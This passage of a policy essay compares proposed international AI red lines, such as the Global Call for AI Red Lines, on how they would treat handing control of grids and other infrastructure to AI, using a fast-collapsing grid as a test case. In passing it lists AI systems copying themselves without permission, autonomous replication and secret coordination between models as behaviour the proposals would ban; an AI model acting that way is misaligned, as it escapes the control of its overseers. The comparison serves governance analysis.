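The best-known list of proposed prohibitions is in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that apply under any circumstances. Its main criteria are that the harm is severe and potentially irreversible. Its examples include delegating nuclear launch authority and using weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Many of its other examples, such as bans on AI systems generating child abuse images or copying themselves without permission, restrict what a system may do rather than which decisions people may hand to it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by an international group of scientists, also concentrates on behaviour such as autonomous replication. None of the Call's examples covers the everyday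 running of a grid, a hospital or a transport system.

The Call overstates what the United States and China have agreed when it describes its nuclear example as a principle they already share. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the example also covers "critical command-and-control decisions".

Critics have complained that the Call does not specify its lines. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its lead organisers, replied that it is intentionally broad and that the exact wording must come from negotiation. That breadth is a sensible way to gather signatures, which include those of 15 Nobel and Turing prize winners, but it gives officials no method for deciding whether a new kind of delegation to machines belongs on the list. The negotiation is also late. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to develop a framework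 for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The table compares the Call with three proposals that do mention infrastructure.

| | Harm | Time available | Proven reliability | Adversaries | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Severe, irreversible | Not used | Wants verification, sets no pass mark | People who misuse AI | Not used |
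| The Future Society | Irreversible, spreading | A reason to protect human deliberation | Weapons must tell fighters from civilians | Jailbreaks | Ripple effects, secret coordination between models |
| *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* | Irreversible, crossing borders | Not used | Proof before deployment | Jailbreaks | Not used |
| Sharma and Pursiainen | Consequences of an error | Can favour the machine | Safety assured by design | People take command in cyberwarfare | Machines stop fast cascades, people take command in large failures |

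How a rule treats time makes the greatest practical difference. Suppose a utility wants an advanced AI model to control voltage on a grid that can collapse within half a minute, as Spain's did in 2025. Participants in the Future Society's discussion proposed, without full consensus, that AI may recommend actions on critical infrastructure but never execute them without a person. That rule would forbid the controller. The OECD article objects only to operating critical infrastructure "without human oversight", so a supervisor who could switch the controller off might be enough. Sharma and Pursiainen's oversight scheme would let the controller act alone if its design and safeguards assured safety.

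An approval rule would make this utility's controller too slow to prevent a collapse, and a supervisor might have too little time to notice an error. The utility could avoid the problem by using a conventional controller, which the Future Society's rule for advanced AI models would not cover.
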